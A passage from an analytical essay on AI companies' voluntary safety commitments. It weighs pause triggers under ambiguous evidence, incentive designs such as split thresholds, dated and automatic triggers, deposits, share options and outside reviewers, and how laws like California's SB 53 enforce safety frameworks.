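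Habryka is right that the promises to pause failed, and Karnofsky is probably right that company policies shaped the laws that have passed. Neither point shows which strategy would have reduced the danger more. Mowshowitz has more hope that a developer will take a stand now than that it will later take the stand it says it will, a practical lesson that Habryka and Karnofsky could perhaps both accept.

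### Was the trigger ever going to work?

Karnofsky's account is also useful evidence about how likely a company is to judge honestly whether a trigger has been met. He had advised Anthropic on the old policy for about a year and a half, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models hadn't crossed the higher danger thresholds, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements.

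Honesty wouldn't have been enough anyway, because the evidence was unclear. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models had passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

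Anthropic had expected a model to cross a clear line, after which the company could warn governments and ask them to act. In practice, a company could spend years unable to prove that its models are either safe or dangerous, a situation Karnofsky calls the "grey zone". If it paused during that time, he thinks, other developers would probably dismiss it as alarmist and carry on.

Anthropic adopted the stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The evidence was as ambiguous as it would have been for a pause, but the company could afford the safeguards. A company is more likely to take precautions on uncertain evidence when they won't ruin the business.

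This suggests replacing one threshold that triggers heavy duties with several that each trigger lighter ones. Suppose a developer would lose 100 by admitting that its model has crossed a threshold. If it denies this, there is a 30 per cent chance that outsiders will find out, in which case it would lose 50. The expected penalty for lying is 15, so it lies. If the same duties are divided equally among ten thresholds, the developer loses only 10 with each admission and does better by telling the truth. This works only if the penalty for a small lie stays large compared with what the developer would save by lying. If people care little about small lies, and the penalty falls from 50 to 5, the developer will lie at every threshold.

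### Designs that join the two

Negotiators can also make a large promise easier to check, most simply by setting dates for parts of it. A developer might promise to have a certain safeguard working by 1 July 2027, or when its models reach a certain test score, whichever comes first. Nobody can dispute that a date has arrived, so in the original example a fixed date raises the chance that the duty begins from 50 per cent to nearly 100. The large promise is then worth as much as the small step if the developer has just an 18 per cent chance of keeping it. However, the date might come too early, so that the developer pays for a safeguard nobody needs yet, or too late, after the danger has arrived.

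An automatic trigger goes further by changing what happens if nobody acts. For example, under the UN resolution that accompanied the Iran nuclear deal, if a party complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia or China couldn't use a veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Similarly, an AI law could make a developer's permission to train larger models lapse after a serious incident unless a regulator renews it.

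Automatic rules still depend on people leaving them in place. In 2011 the US Congress arranged for large spending cuts to take effect automatically if it failed to agree on a plan to reduce the deficit. The cuts were meant to be unpleasant enough to make the parties compromise. The parties still didn't agree, and the cuts began in March 2013 after a two-month delay. By the end of that year Congress had voted to soften the limits for the next two years, and it later did so again, so the trigger worked, but not for as long as planned. Karnofsky would add that this flexibility is sometimes good, because a rule written years earlier can require the wrong action.

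Deposits are most useful at the end of an exchange. If each government in the ten-item swap left slightly more than 10 with a third party until both had finished, neither would gain by defaulting on the last item, even if they never expected to deal with each other again. Such a deposit is much more practical than the escrow needed to restrain a country with overwhelming power, because it has to cover only the last step.

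Companies might use shares in a similar way. A reader commenting on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* suggested that Anthropic could sell an option to exchange two OpenAI shares and $1,000 for one Anthropic share. OpenAI could buy such options before agreeing to slow down. Suppose an OpenAI share is worth $400 and an Anthropic share $1,500. Using the option would cost $1,800, so OpenAI wouldn't use it. If Anthropic broke its word and pulled ahead, its shares might rise to $3,000 while OpenAI's fell to $300. OpenAI could then pay $1,600 in cash and shares for an Anthropic share worth $3,000.

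The idea is clever because OpenAI wouldn't have to prove that anyone had cheated. But OpenAI would receive the same compensation if Anthropic got ahead by inventing a better product, so the option would also punish honest success. Competition authorities might object to rivals owning rights to each other's shares. The option also wouldn't help the public if the broken promise led to a disaster.

A company can also let someone outside it decide when a duty begins. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, an early critique, argued that developers must define their risk thresholds so that outsiders can tell when a company has broken its commitment and the company can't change the thresholds later to suit itself. An outside judge also takes the decision away from people whose salaries depend on it.

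Suitable outside reviewers are hard to find. Karnofsky explained that Anthropic made outside review of its risk reports compulsory only at a very high level of capability, although it had begun trying it earlier. Reviewers would see sensitive information and could damage the company with an unfair verdict that it couldn't easily answer in public. Many Anthropic employees also have friends at the non-profits that might do the reviews, and some could become donors to those non-profits. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has sections on how to select reviewers and what access to give them.

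A judge would face the same grey zone as the company, so the agreement needs to specify who wins when the evidence is unclear. Ambiguous results will trigger the duty if the developer has to show that its model is below the threshold, but not if the judge has to show that it is above. Putting the burden of proof on the developer is clearly better for a safeguard that is easy to adopt. But for a pause lasting years, developers will almost certainly refuse to sign unless the same rule also binds their competitors.

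If a legislature turns a tested pledge into a rule for everyone, as Karnofsky hoped in 2024, no company need fear that its rivals will carry on while it holds back. This is the strongest reason to replace a pledge with a law. Mowshowitz turned the argument against Karnofsky, reasoning that if governments mostly require what companies have already committed to, companies that stop making commitments give governments less to require.

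California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This makes promises that companies wrote voluntarily enforceable. But a company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why, and a $1 million fine is trivial compared with the value of a frontier model. The law may also make companies more cautious about what they promise, since a vague framework is harder to violate. A legislature could prevent this by setting minimum requirements for the frameworks and writing into the law the dates when those requirements will increase. A developer that wanted to avoid the next increase would then have to persuade legislators to vote for a delay.
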